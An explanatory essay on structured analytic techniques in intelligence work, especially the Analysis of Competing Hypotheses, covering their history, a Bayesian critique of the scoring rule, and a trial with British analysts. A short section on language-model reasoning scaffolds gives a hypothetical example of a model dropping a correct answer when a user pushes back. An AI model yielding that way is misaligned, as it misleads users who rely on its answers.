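# Do structured reasoning procedures reduce error, in analysts and in language models?

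## What are structured reasoning procedures, and why were analysts told to use them?

A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure that an intelligence analyst follows to make reasoning explicit and to reduce bias. Without one, readers see the analyst's conclusion and some of the evidence, but have to trust the reasoning that connects them. With one, the analyst writes that reasoning down, for instance as a list of assumptions or a table that compares the evidence with rival explanations. American and British intelligence services trained their analysts in such procedures after two failures: the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken belief, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. More recently, developers have begun to write similar instructions for AI language models, hoping for more reliable answers. Experiments are needed to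 find out whether people or models make fewer mistakes as a result, but the intelligence services mostly adopted the procedures without running any.

### Three families of technique

The usual reference on these procedures is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 45-page manual published in March 2009 that sorts twelve techniques into three groups. "Tradecraft" means the profession's working methods.

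| Family | Purpose | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Bring assumptions, arguments and gaps in the evidence into view | Key assumptions check; quality of information check; indicators of change; Analysis of Competing Hypotheses |
| Contrarian | Challenge the current view | Devil's advocacy; Team A/Team B; high-impact/low-probability analysis; "What if?" analysis |
| Imaginative | Produce new perspectives and alternative outcomes | Brainstorming; outside-in thinking; red team analysis; alternative futures analysis |

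In a key assumptions check, the analyst writes down every premise behind a judgement, challenges each one, and keeps only those that must be true for the judgement to stand. *A Tradecraft Primer* illustrates this with the 2002 Washington sniper case, in which investigators narrowed their profile of the suspect too early. Devil's advocacy means building the best possible case against a view that colleagues hold firmly. In red teaming, analysts put themselves in an adversary's position and work out what they would do. In scenario work, which the Primer calls alternative futures analysis, they systematically vary the main uncertainties and describe the futures that result. The best-known technique is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst rates every item of evidence against every hypothesis and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

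All twelve procedures are based on the idea that errors arise because people interpret new information through expectations they already hold, and those expectations resist change. Expertise may make this worse, since an experienced analyst has a long record of being right with the old expectations.

### What the techniques are supposed to improve

The fault that comes up most often is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to give such evidence more weight. An analyst convinced that a factory makes weapons may read guards at the gate as a sign of secrecy, but may also read their absence as a sign of deception.

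Four other terms are easiest to explain with numbers, so this section uses an exercise from *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018). British analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a detainee belonged to. The Dengo made up 45% of the local population, the Conda 30%, the Bango 20% and the Acanda 5%. These percentages are base rates. A base rate is how common something is before one considers the evidence about the particular case.

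One of the twelve clues in the exercise is that the detainee speaks a language called Zimban, as do three-quarters of the Acanda and the Conda but only a quarter of the Bango and the Dengo. Among the 2,000 local people, there are therefore 850 Zimban speakers: 75 Acanda, 450 Conda, 100 Bango and 225 Dengo. From this clue alone, the chance that the detainee is Acanda is 75 in 850, or about 9%. The clue fits the Acanda very well, but an analyst who considered only fit would miss that they are still improbable because there are so few of them.

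Diagnosticity is how well an item of evidence separates one hypothesis from another. Speaking Zimban separates Conda from Dengo by three to one but does not separate Conda from Acanda. Real intelligence is often weak in the same way. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a study of what behavioural science could offer the agencies, gives the example of a government that recalls its diplomats or puts its forces on alert. Either step could mean that the government intends to attack or that it hopes to prevent an attack.

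Accuracy is how close a judgement comes to the truth or to the correct probability. An analyst who puts the chance of Acanda at 30% on the Zimban clue alone is about 21 percentage points out. Coherence is whether a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability, for example by summing to 100% over all the possibilities. Giving the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 45% is incoherent, because the total is 135%. An analyst who gives each tribe 25% is coherent but has ignored everything in the file. A procedure could therefore make an analyst's probabilities more coherent without making them more accurate.

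### From optional method to official standard

Senior officials wanted a formal check on consensus long before 2001. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes an early attempt to create one. Three weeks after the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel, which US agencies had failed to foresee, the CIA's director, William Colby, wrote to Henry Kissinger that "somehow we must build into our analytical process an automatic challenge". Colby's staff spent most of 1974 on a proposal for an official devil's advocate, but nothing came of it. They interviewed the managers who would have to work with one, and most disliked the idea. The managers objected that people who know they are playing a role drift into extreme positions, that deadlines were too short, and that a policymaker would not know what to do with a dissent nobody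 believed. The staff also noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect.

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, made the psychological case for changing how analysts work by applying laboratory findings about human judgement to intelligence problems. The CIA published his collected argument as *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). In the foreword, Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA manager, wrote that the work had first impressed him some 18 years earlier and that many CIA officers were sceptical of treatises on how to think. According to Jack Davis's introduction to the book, reprinted in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, MacEachin promoted "linchpin analysis", a form of structured argument named for the assumptions that hold a judgement together. Davis also developed structured methods at the CIA. According to Mandel and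 colleagues, these methods remained largely optional tricks of the trade through the 1990s.

The two failures changed that, although they were of different kinds. A study of the agencies' analysis by RAND, a research institute that does much work for the US government, pointed out that reviews of the period before September 11 dealt mainly with relations between the CIA and the FBI and with how the FBI worked. RAND's researchers still thought that analysis was central in both cases. After the attacks, the CIA's director set up a Red Cell, a unit to challenge prevailing views. Iraq fitted Heuer's diagnosis more closely. Analysts had assumed that the country was continuing its weapons programmes, and the Primer now lists this among strategic assumptions that went unchallenged, alongside the American belief in 1941 that Japan would avoid all-out war. In *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004),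 an internal CIA review of tradecraft, the head of analysis compared the job to doing a 1,000-piece jigsaw with 200 of the pieces and no picture on the lid, and promised more "contrarian analyses".

In December 2004 Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. The act's text is much looser than researchers often suggest when they write that it made structured techniques compulsory. Mandel and colleagues say that it "mandated" them, and the thesis *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* says that it obliges analysts to use them.

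Section 1017 gave the Director 180 days to establish a process and assign a person or body to ensure that the agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their information and conclusions, "as appropriate". Section 1019 required the Director to assign someone to ensure that finished reports are timely, objective, free of political considerations, based on all available sources, and in line with "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". That official must review reports regularly, and the reviews should cover, among other things, whether a report includes alternative analyses "where appropriate". Neither section mentions structured analytic techniques, ACH or any written procedure, and neither gives instructions to individual analysts.

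"Alternative analysis" is also a broad term. The act equates it, in a parenthesis, with "red-team analysis", which is only one of the Primer's twelve techniques. Marchio uses it for everything from devil's advocates to simply comparing hypotheses. An agency could meet the requirement with a well-argued paragraph on what else might explain the facts.

Section 1019 led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (McMahon, 2024), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in June 2007. The version now in force, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015, with later amendments), comes closer to prescribing a method. Analysts "must employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", and must consider contrary information. They must also meet nine tradecraft standards. Under one, reports should "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses",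 especially when uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would matter a great deal. Another requires analysts to express likelihood in fixed terms, so that "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%. A third calls for judgements that are as accurate as the available information allows. ODNI doesn't name a technique here either, so a careful analyst could comply by filling in an ACH matrix or by checking for bias in some other way.

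Training made the techniques routine. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's counterpart to the CIA, issued its own manual, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), as a companion to the CIA's and built its foundation courses on it. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), cites a senior DIA officer on the agency's policy of teaching four key techniques to every new analyst. It also mentions a set of 28 structured methods that Marine Corps intelligence developed with RAND for the battlefield. In 2022 Congress added a requirement for annual training, now a note in the U.S. Code, but that training covers the analytic standards, which leave the choice of technique open.

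Britain made similar reforms after Lord Butler's official review of the intelligence on Iraq, published in 2004. The review found, among other things, that readers took "likely" and "probable" to mean different degrees of certainty, when the drafters had used the words interchangeably. ODNI's later scale puts both words in the same band. By 2013 the Ministry of Defence had a handbook that recommended ACH as a way to weigh all the evidence against all the hypotheses objectively. The methods were largely imported. When Mandel and colleagues ran their experiment, the British analysts' ACH course drew on a textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson and on material from Pherson's American firm.

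### Adoption before testing

Proponents openly justified the techniques by their face validity, meaning that they looked as if they should work, before anyone had tested whether they did. Heuer and Pherson, whom Artner and colleagues quote, argued that a technique has face validity if it was designed to address a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to succeed. This is a reasonable basis for trying a technique but a poor one for believing that it works, because the people judging whether it appears to succeed are those who use it and have already taken the time to learn it.

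In the Primer, the US government claims more than face validity for ACH, calling it a "highly effective technique" for absorbing and evaluating large amounts of data. Mandel and colleagues point out that the Primer cites no evidence for this claim. In 2009 Heuer acknowledged that no part of the intelligence community had the remit or the resources to test the techniques systematically. Two years later the National Research Council, whose committee had heard presentations in favour of wider use, said the agencies should evaluate every method under conditions as close as possible to those that analysts face.

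In 2014, Artner and colleagues at RAND looked for such evaluations. They interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists from a range of agencies and found no agency that routinely measured how often its analysts used the techniques or how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The agencies and ODNI did grade samples of finished reports against the tradecraft standards. But the graders did not look at the effect of techniques or try to assess whether the judgements had turned out to be right, even though ODNI had made accuracy one of the standards.

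The effects of the techniques are hard to measure. A finished report often does not show how its writers reached their conclusions, so a reviewer may be unable to tell whether they used a technique at all. Even when they clearly did, they might have reached the same view without it. Advocates also value the techniques for more than accuracy, including for opening an analyst's reasoning to colleagues and getting groups to work together. These difficulties may excuse the lack of a verdict, but they do not support a favourable one. Artner and colleagues nonetheless suggest at one point that the money and staff the agencies had put into the techniques imply a generally good experience with them, which comes close to treating adoption as evidence of merit.

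The same researchers then read 63 finished reports, in three batches, to count how often analysts used the techniques. Of 29 long CIA assessments published during two weeks of July 2014, six explicitly used a technique. So did four of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, though two of those four confined the technique to a box or an appendix. The third batch was a random sample of 20 CIA and DIA documents from 2013, and eight of them showed some sign of a technique. In total, 18 of the 63 reports (29%) showed at least some sign of a technique, about a decade after the reforms.

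The sample is small, and RAND offered it only as an illustration. If anything, it should have overstated how often analysts use the techniques, because the CIA was reputed to promote them most and the first batch consisted of the agency's longest form of current report, where analysts have the most room for them. Some writers may have used a technique early on and not mentioned it, but RAND thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, almost all of which included a note on how the research was done. Ten of the 18 cases were scenarios, and none was ACH, the technique the Primer endorses most strongly. Almost everyone interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for reports with short deadlines, which may partly explain the low numbers.

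### The same hope for language models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to plausibly continue any text it receives. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model. A reasoning scaffold is a set of instructions in the prompt, or a program around the model, that makes the model reason in set steps. For example, a developer might instruct a model to list three possible explanations and note the evidence against each before answering. Or the developer might write a program that sends the model's first answer back to it, asks it to criticize and revise that answer, and passes on only the revised version.

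Developers hope that scaffolds will improve accuracy and also robustness, which means giving the same correct answer when wording, framing, irrelevant detail or social pressure changes. Suppose a model correctly names the capital of Australia as Canberra, and switches to Sydney when the user replies "I'm fairly sure that's wrong". The model had the right answer and was not robust. (A model that insists on Sydney however one asks is merely consistent.)

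A language model that adopts the user's suggestion, or builds its whole answer around the first explanation it produces, looks much like an analyst with confirmation bias, so it makes sense that people who know the analysts' techniques would try them on models. The techniques are already written in plain English that can be pasted into a prompt, and using them leaves a written record that a person can inspect. The analysts' main complaint, about the extra steps, also applies much less to a model, which needs only seconds or minutes and some computing power to complete them. A prompt modelled on ACH therefore seems as plausible on its face as ACH did in 1999, and takes far less effort to use.

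Developers of language models, however, have much less excuse for not testing a reasoning procedure. They can give the same model a thousand questions with known answers, with and without the procedure, and count the errors. No intelligence service could do this with its estimate of Iraq's weapons, which it wrote once, under pressure, while the answer was still unknown.

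## How does the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses work, and is its scoring rule sound?

Richards Heuer devised ACH in the 1970s for CIA analysts working on especially difficult problems. He complained that people ordinarily pick the explanation that looks most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop when it does. Much of that evidence may fit other explanations equally well, but the analyst never finds out. Few people can keep five hypotheses in mind and compare a dozen facts with each, so Heuer had analysts write the comparison down in a table. The dispute is about how the analyst gets from a completed table to a conclusion, since hardly anyone objects to the table itself.

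### The eight steps

Heuer set out the procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book. He worked through an example, using invented evidence, that asked whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993.

1. List the hypotheses. A group of analysts with different perspectives brainstorms every possibility and drops only those that evidence has disproved. A hypothesis that merely lacks support stays in, because an enemy who plans a deception well will leave little sign of it.
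2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything one would expect to see but does not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and rate how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Delete items that do not help to separate the hypotheses, and reword, merge or add hypotheses where necessary.
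5. Work down the columns and rank the hypotheses provisionally, looking for evidence against each one. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or if an adversary had planted them.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are relative to one another, and why the rejected ones failed.
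8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be going wrong.

Heuer thought the third step was probably the most important, because working along the rows shows how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses, which he called its diagnosticity. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is. In the Iraqi matrix, Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation is useless for telling the hypotheses apart because he might not mean it, so it is consistent with all of them. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents is more useful, because it is more likely if Iraq is planning something.

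### Counting only the minuses

Heuer let analysts choose their own notation. In the version that Mandel and colleagues describe, the analyst rates each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to +2 (highly consistent) and adds up only the negative ratings. Heuer disregarded the positive ratings because, he argued, anyone can compile a long list of facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas clear evidence against one is hard to find.

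Mandel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented hypotheses and five items of evidence. Hypothesis A has ratings of {2, 2, 2, 2, −2}, and Hypothesis B has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. Four items strongly support A and one strongly opposes it, while one item weakly supports B and one weakly opposes it. An analyst who adds up only the negative ratings scores A at −2 and B at −1, and concludes that B is more likely.

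Whether this is a mistake depends on what the ratings mean. Suppose +2 means that one would see the evidence 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true, +1 means 75%, 0 means 50%, −1 means 25% and −2 means 10%. If the items are independent, all five would occur together about 6.6% of the time under A (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 2.3% of the time under B, so the evidence favours A by nearly three to one.

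Adding up penalties is still a reasonable way to compare hypotheses. If we score each hypothesis by multiplying together the probabilities it gives to the items of evidence, each item can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, and the hypothesis whose score falls least comes out ahead. But the penalties have to be the right size, and in ACH they are not. ACH gives no penalty to a hypothesis under which we would see the evidence 90% of the time, and none to one under which we would see it 50% of the time. After four such items, the evidence should favor the first hypothesis over the second by a factor of about ten.

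The line between −1 and −2 is also a matter of taste. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count weakly against A and three count more strongly against B. All three give A a total of −5. The first readily uses −2, gives B a total of −6 and favours A. The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, which makes a tie. The third seldom uses −2, gives B a total of −3 and favours B. (The paper states the first and third rankings the wrong way round, but its point stands.)

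Not all versions of ACH use the same scoring rule, so two analysts could both report using ACH after following quite different rules. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, describe a later form by Heuer and Pherson in which a source's credibility changes the penalty. The penalty for a highly inconsistent item is 2.8 points if its credibility is high and 1.4 if it is low. The British Ministry of Defence's handbook departs much further from the original. Analysts using it score each item from 0 to 4 according to how likely it would be if the hypothesis were true, and add up all the scores, so that supporting evidence counts.

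### Bayes' rule and the Zuma tribes

Critics compare the scoring rule with Bayes' rule, the theorem that gives the probability of a hypothesis H once one has taken evidence E into account:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and a base rate can often supply it. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the hypotheses. Dividing by this total makes the final probabilities sum to 100%. If there are several independent items of evidence, their combined likelihood is the product of their individual likelihoods.

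The four-tribe exercise was designed so that this rule gives an answer. In it, the analyst's government has captured a randomly chosen man in a region called Zuma and questioned him under a truth serum, so his answers are accurate. Two of the tribes, the Acanda and the Conda, are hostile. The table shows what percentage of each tribe matches the man on each of the twelve clues.

| What the analyst knows about the man | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
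|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Uses social media | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Speaks Zebin | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Employed | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Does not practise a religion | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Not from a large family | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Not educated to age 16 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Not of high social and economic status | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Speaks Zimban | 75 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
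| No political affiliation | 25 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Wears traditional clothing | 75 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Does not have fair skin | 75 | 50 | 60 | 40 |

Multiplying the twelve figures in the Acanda column (0.10 × 0.75 × 0.50 and so on) gives a likelihood of about 9.3 in a million. The tribes also differ in size. Of 100 million Zumans, 5 million would be Acanda, and about 46 of those would match the man on every point. So would 82 of the 20 million Bango, 256 of the 30 million Conda and 171 of the 45 million Dengo. Of these 555 people, 256 are Conda, so the correct probability that the man is Conda is 46%.

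| Tribe | Base rate | Matches per million members | Probability if one ignores base rates | Correct probability | ACH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 9.3 | 36% | 8% | −7 |
| Bango | 20% | 4.1 | 16% | 15% | −7 |
| Conda | 30% | 8.5 | 33% | 46% | −7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 3.8 | 15% | 31% | −9 |

An analyst who weighed all twelve clues perfectly but forgot the base rates would choose the Acanda, the smallest tribe in Zuma. The same analyst would put the chance that the man belongs to a hostile tribe at 69%, when it is really 54%. None of the eight steps tells the analyst to consider base rates. (In the experiment, about a third of the analysts chose the Conda, with or without ACH.)

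The ACH scores in the last column come from giving −2 to any figure of 10% or less, −1 to any other figure below 50%, and 0 to the rest. The Acanda, Bango and Conda tie, and the Dengo come last although they are the second most likely. Changing the cutoff between −1 and −2 would not break the tie, because the three tied tribes each have two figures of 10%, three of 25% and no other figure below 50%. They differ only in their base rates and in how well the favourable clues fit them, and the analyst has discarded both.

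Deleting evidence in the fourth step can change the result. An analyst might drop the employment and status clues because the figures for every tribe are low. The Conda would then come first with −3, and the other three tribes would tie on −5. This is the right answer for a bad reason, because the two deleted clues together favour the Acanda over the Conda by about six to one.

Adding the tribes' population shares as a thirteenth row would not fix the scores, even if, as a defender of ACH could argue, Heuer's "evidence" includes background assumptions and so allows such a row. No row can lower a hypothesis's score by more than two points, however rare the hypothesis is. On the same scale, the scores would become −9 for the Acanda, −8 for the Bango, −8 for the Conda and −10 for the Dengo. The Conda would still tie with the Bango, even though the Bango are only a third as likely.

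A better defence of leaving base rates out is that analysts rarely have the data to calculate them for real intelligence questions. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, call finding base rates one of the main problems in applying probability to real cases, and distinguish events that recur from events that can happen only once. Even so, a rough idea of what is common can prevent a serious mistake. They repeat an example from Frank Stech and Christopher Elsaesser of the MITRE Corporation, in which an analyst learns that there is krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and infers a nuclear enrichment programme. Oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. An analyst using ACH properly would catch part of the error by asking how consistent the krypton is with there being no such programme, but ACH doesn't prompt the analyst to consider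 that pipelines are much more common than enrichment programmes.

### What the ratings leave open

Analysts have to rate "consistency" thousands of times in a career without being told exactly what it means. Mandel and colleagues list several possible meanings, including the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a feeling that the two resemble each other. The two probabilities can differ widely. For the Acanda and the Zimban clue, they are 75% and 9% respectively. One analyst might therefore enter +1 and another −2, even though both have the correct figures.

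Heuer suggested the first meaning, but only as an optional refinement for analysts who wanted to put numbers in the cells. Pope and Jøsang think his general description fits either meaning.

Analysts must also decide what counts as one item of evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that analysts get no guidance on how to divide evidence up or what to do when items overlap. If two informants heard the same rumour from the same person, the rumour can fill two rows and count twice against a hypothesis. The paper cites an experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent.

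Overlap between clues can change which tribe is most probable. In every tribe, the share of people under 40 equals the share who do not practise a religion, so these could be the same people. If they were, the clue about religion would add nothing once one knew the man's age. Removing it from the Bayesian calculation cuts the probability of Conda from 46% to 16% and puts the Bango first with 47%. The official answer therefore assumes that the clues are independent within each tribe. Both papers on the experiment acknowledge this assumption and defend it on the grounds that the analysts' written answers gave no sign that they had considered connections between clues. Bayes' rule can account for overlap by using the probability of the second clue given both the hypothesis and the first clue, but a count of minuses cannot.

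Mandel and colleagues also suspect that analysts neglect supporting evidence because of a misapplication of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper argued that scientists can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan disproves "all swans are white", however many white swans have been seen. Most intelligence hypotheses are about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and few facts could refute such a hypothesis outright. The man's age counts heavily against his being Acanda, but one Acanda in ten is under 40. Every figure in the table of clues is above zero, so no clue eliminates any tribe.

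Heuer's wording was more cautious than this criticism implies. He wrote that the scientific method could not be applied in full to intuitive judgement, and that a single inconsistent item "may be" sufficient grounds for rejecting a hypothesis. But he was wrong to treat supporting evidence as far less significant in general than inconsistent evidence. Supporting evidence is worthless if it fits every hypothesis equally well, but if it fits one much better than the others, it is also evidence against the others and is just as informative.

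### Heuer's defence

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called the count of minuses "only a rough ranking", because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a plus or minus cannot capture degrees of inconsistency. He did not claim that the count gives a probability, and he wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." Much of the criticism of the arithmetic therefore applies to a ranking that he expected analysts to overrule.

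An analyst who ignores base rates gets the ranking of the tribes wrong as well as the percentages, which weakens the ranking defence. Leaving the decision to the analyst also has a drawback. Heuer advised analysts who disagreed with the matrix to add the factors they had left out until it reflected their best judgement. This is sensible if they have forgotten something, but it also lets an analyst committed to one hypothesis keep adding rows until the matrix supports it, which the procedure was meant to prevent.

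His case for the other steps is stronger, and their benefits don't depend on adding up minuses. Analysts have to spend time on hypotheses they would otherwise have dismissed, and often discover that the evidence for their favourite also fits its rivals. They may also find that their conclusion depends on only two or three facts, which they can then check. Because the matrix records each judgement, colleagues who disagree can find the cell where their judgements differ.

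Heuer's best example is India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which surprised the American agencies because they had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argued that an analyst using ACH would certainly have included the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and would have asked whether to expect any visible evidence if that were true. That is an excellent question, but Heuer wrote after the tests, when anyone could name the missing hypothesis. An analyst in April 1998 could have completed all eight steps without thinking of it. Heuer promised only a better chance of a correct answer, and he accepted that no procedure could guarantee one.

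He and Pherson also did not present their methods as finished. Extracts from their textbook in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) describe it partly as a manual of procedures for testing, evaluating and validating the techniques.

### Proposed repairs

Pope and Jøsang keep the matrix but replace the scoring. The analyst estimates a base rate for each hypothesis and each item of evidence. For most items, the analyst then judges how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Software combines these judgements using subjective logic, a probability calculus that also represents how unsure people are of their own estimates. The software also calculates diagnosticity, so the analyst no longer has to guess which items matter most.

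*BARD* (2020) presents a structured technique that helps a group build a Bayesian network, a diagram of the probabilistic links between hypotheses and evidence. The group can show that two items overlap by drawing a link between them. Intelligence agencies had already considered using Bayes' rule. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* acknowledges that nobody can reduce a broad estimate of a foreign country to a set of odds, but recommends the theorem for strategic warning, the search for signs of a major and imminent threat.

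Other researchers have rebuilt ACH as a set of arguments. In *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021), an item of evidence "attacks" each hypothesis it is inconsistent with, and the analyst can calculate how much a further piece of evidence would be worth. Because only inconsistencies produce attacks, the method still leaves out support for a hypothesis. Another variant, Arg-ACH, has analysts write down the premises behind each conclusion and answer critical questions about them. Dhami and colleagues report that students using Arg-ACH searched more completely and made their assumptions more explicit than students using plain ACH, but doubt that this would make judgements more accurate. Johansson (2024), in *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis*, finds it unclear how much of ACH or of Bayesian analysis belongs in an argument map.

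ACH gives analysts no rule for deciding when one hypothesis is far enough ahead to accept. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) proposes accepting the leading hypothesis only if it reaches a set threshold and beats the others by a set margin.

For the simplest repair, an analyst with a pencil and a calculator could use Heuer's optional refinement and write in each cell the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then add a row of base rates and multiply down the columns. For the Zuma tribes, this calculation takes 48 likelihoods and four base rates. On a real case, the analyst would have to guess most of these numbers. In *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"*, Heuer described the techniques as simple tools for the average analyst, who has no training in statistical analysis and often no interest in it.

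## What happened when the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses was tested?

ACH could reduce error despite its poor scoring rule, because filling in the matrix makes people consider every hypothesis and every item of evidence. That might prevent more mistakes than counting minuses causes. Researchers were slow to test whether it does. Five years after Heuer's book appeared, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) could cite only one earlier test of whether ACH works. Later experiments mostly found that people using ACH were about as accurate as people using their own methods, and sometimes less coherent.

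### The trial with British analysts

The most direct test of accuracy used the Zuma detainee problem, which has a correct probability for each tribe. The participants were fifty analysts from a British intelligence organisation, with an average age of 28 and an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take the organisation's half-day ACH course and then apply the eight steps to the problem. The other half worked on it before taking the course, with two blank pages and an instruction to consider how likely each hypothesis was and which facts were most diagnostic. Everyone then gave a probability for each tribe and rated the usefulness of the twelve clues. Mandel and colleagues analysed these answers, and Dhami and colleagues analysed the written workings of the same 50 people.

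The analysts' probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. Numbers picked at random would have been wrong by 33. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, which means that chance could easily have produced it even if ACH had no effect. Plausible effects of ACH ranged from a two-point reduction in error to an 11-point increase. Mandel and colleagues write of a small detrimental effect on accuracy, but these results don't establish one. Still, any benefit is probably too small to justify half a day of training.

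The extra error came from the ACH users setting their probabilities too high overall. The probabilities of the four tribes should sum to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's numbers to sum to 100%, the gap in accuracy shrank to about one point, so the ACH users were otherwise no worse at telling the tribes apart. The ACH matrix gives each hypothesis a column of minuses rather than a probability, and none of the eight steps includes checking that the probabilities add up.

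ACH also hardly improved how analysts ranked the hypotheses, which a defender could say is what Heuer designed it to do. Mandel and colleagues correlated each analyst's ordering of the tribes with the correct one, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The average was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without. Nine of the 25 ACH users chose the Conda, the right answer, as did eight of the 24 other analysts who reached a conclusion. Guessing would have produced about six in each group.

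The one large benefit of ACH was in judging which clues were useful. The researchers compared analysts' ratings of each clue's usefulness with how much the clue would improve the chance of naming the right tribe. The correlation averaged 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the other. Working along the rows of the matrix seems to have taught analysts which evidence mattered, as Heuer said it would.

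The analysts who used ACH then failed to use their ratings of the clues when they estimated probabilities. Among analysts without ACH, those who rated the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities (the correlation between rating quality and error was −0.42). Among ACH users there was almost no such link (−0.10). Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this result and call for replication. They tentatively suggest that ACH makes analysts compare hypotheses one item of evidence at a time, but then combines the items only by summing the minuses, which discards much of what the analysts have just learned.

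Both groups did so badly that a difference between them would have been hard to detect. The researchers took the numbers each analyst had given, scaled them to sum to 100%, and shuffled them among the tribes. This raised the average error only from 13 points to 16, so the analysts had little idea which tribes were more likely than others. Since they had little accuracy to lose, the result weakens any claim that ACH did harm. It doesn't explain why ACH failed to help, because there was plenty of room for improvement.

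### How the analysts used the method

The analysts' written workings show that ACH improved some parts of their approach to the problem and worsened others. Some totals in the right-hand column are below 25 because some analysts' notes did not show what they had done.

| What the analyst did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve clues as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
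| Took account of how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether a changed assumption would alter the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only the evidence against each tribe | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Scored the clues consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
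| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |

Nearly everyone in both groups listed all four tribes as hypotheses, but ACH users did more to identify the relevant clues, judge how diagnostic they were and test their conclusions. The trained analysts mostly ignored base rates, which are not part of ACH's eight steps, while half of the untrained analysts used them without prompting. The training may have made analysts less likely to use base rates.

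Five of the 25 analysts trained in ACH followed its defining rule, which is to count only the inconsistent evidence. Another 19 added up the evidence on both sides, as most untrained analysts did. The trial therefore tested how newly trained analysts use ACH rather than the method as Heuer wrote it.

The inconsistent scoring is harder to defend. Only one of the 25 analysts using ACH applied the same standard throughout. Dhami and colleagues attribute this partly to the method's lack of a clear boundary between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent". They also count it as a fault that nine ACH users reached conclusions that contradicted their own revised matrices. This is less clearly a mistake, because Heuer told analysts to make the decision themselves rather than take it from the matrix. But the mismatch weakens the claim that the matrix reliably shows colleagues how an analyst reached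 a judgement.

Sixteen of the 25 untrained analysts drew a matrix without being told to, and 14 of those used the ACH layout, with hypotheses across the top. Of the 20 whose workings showed how they combined evidence, only four relied on supporting evidence alone. So most of these analysts already did much of what the course was meant to teach, and showed little sign of the confirmation bias it was meant to reduce. However, they had no reason to favour any of the four invented tribes at the start, and an experiment on confirmation bias has to give people a belief to defend.

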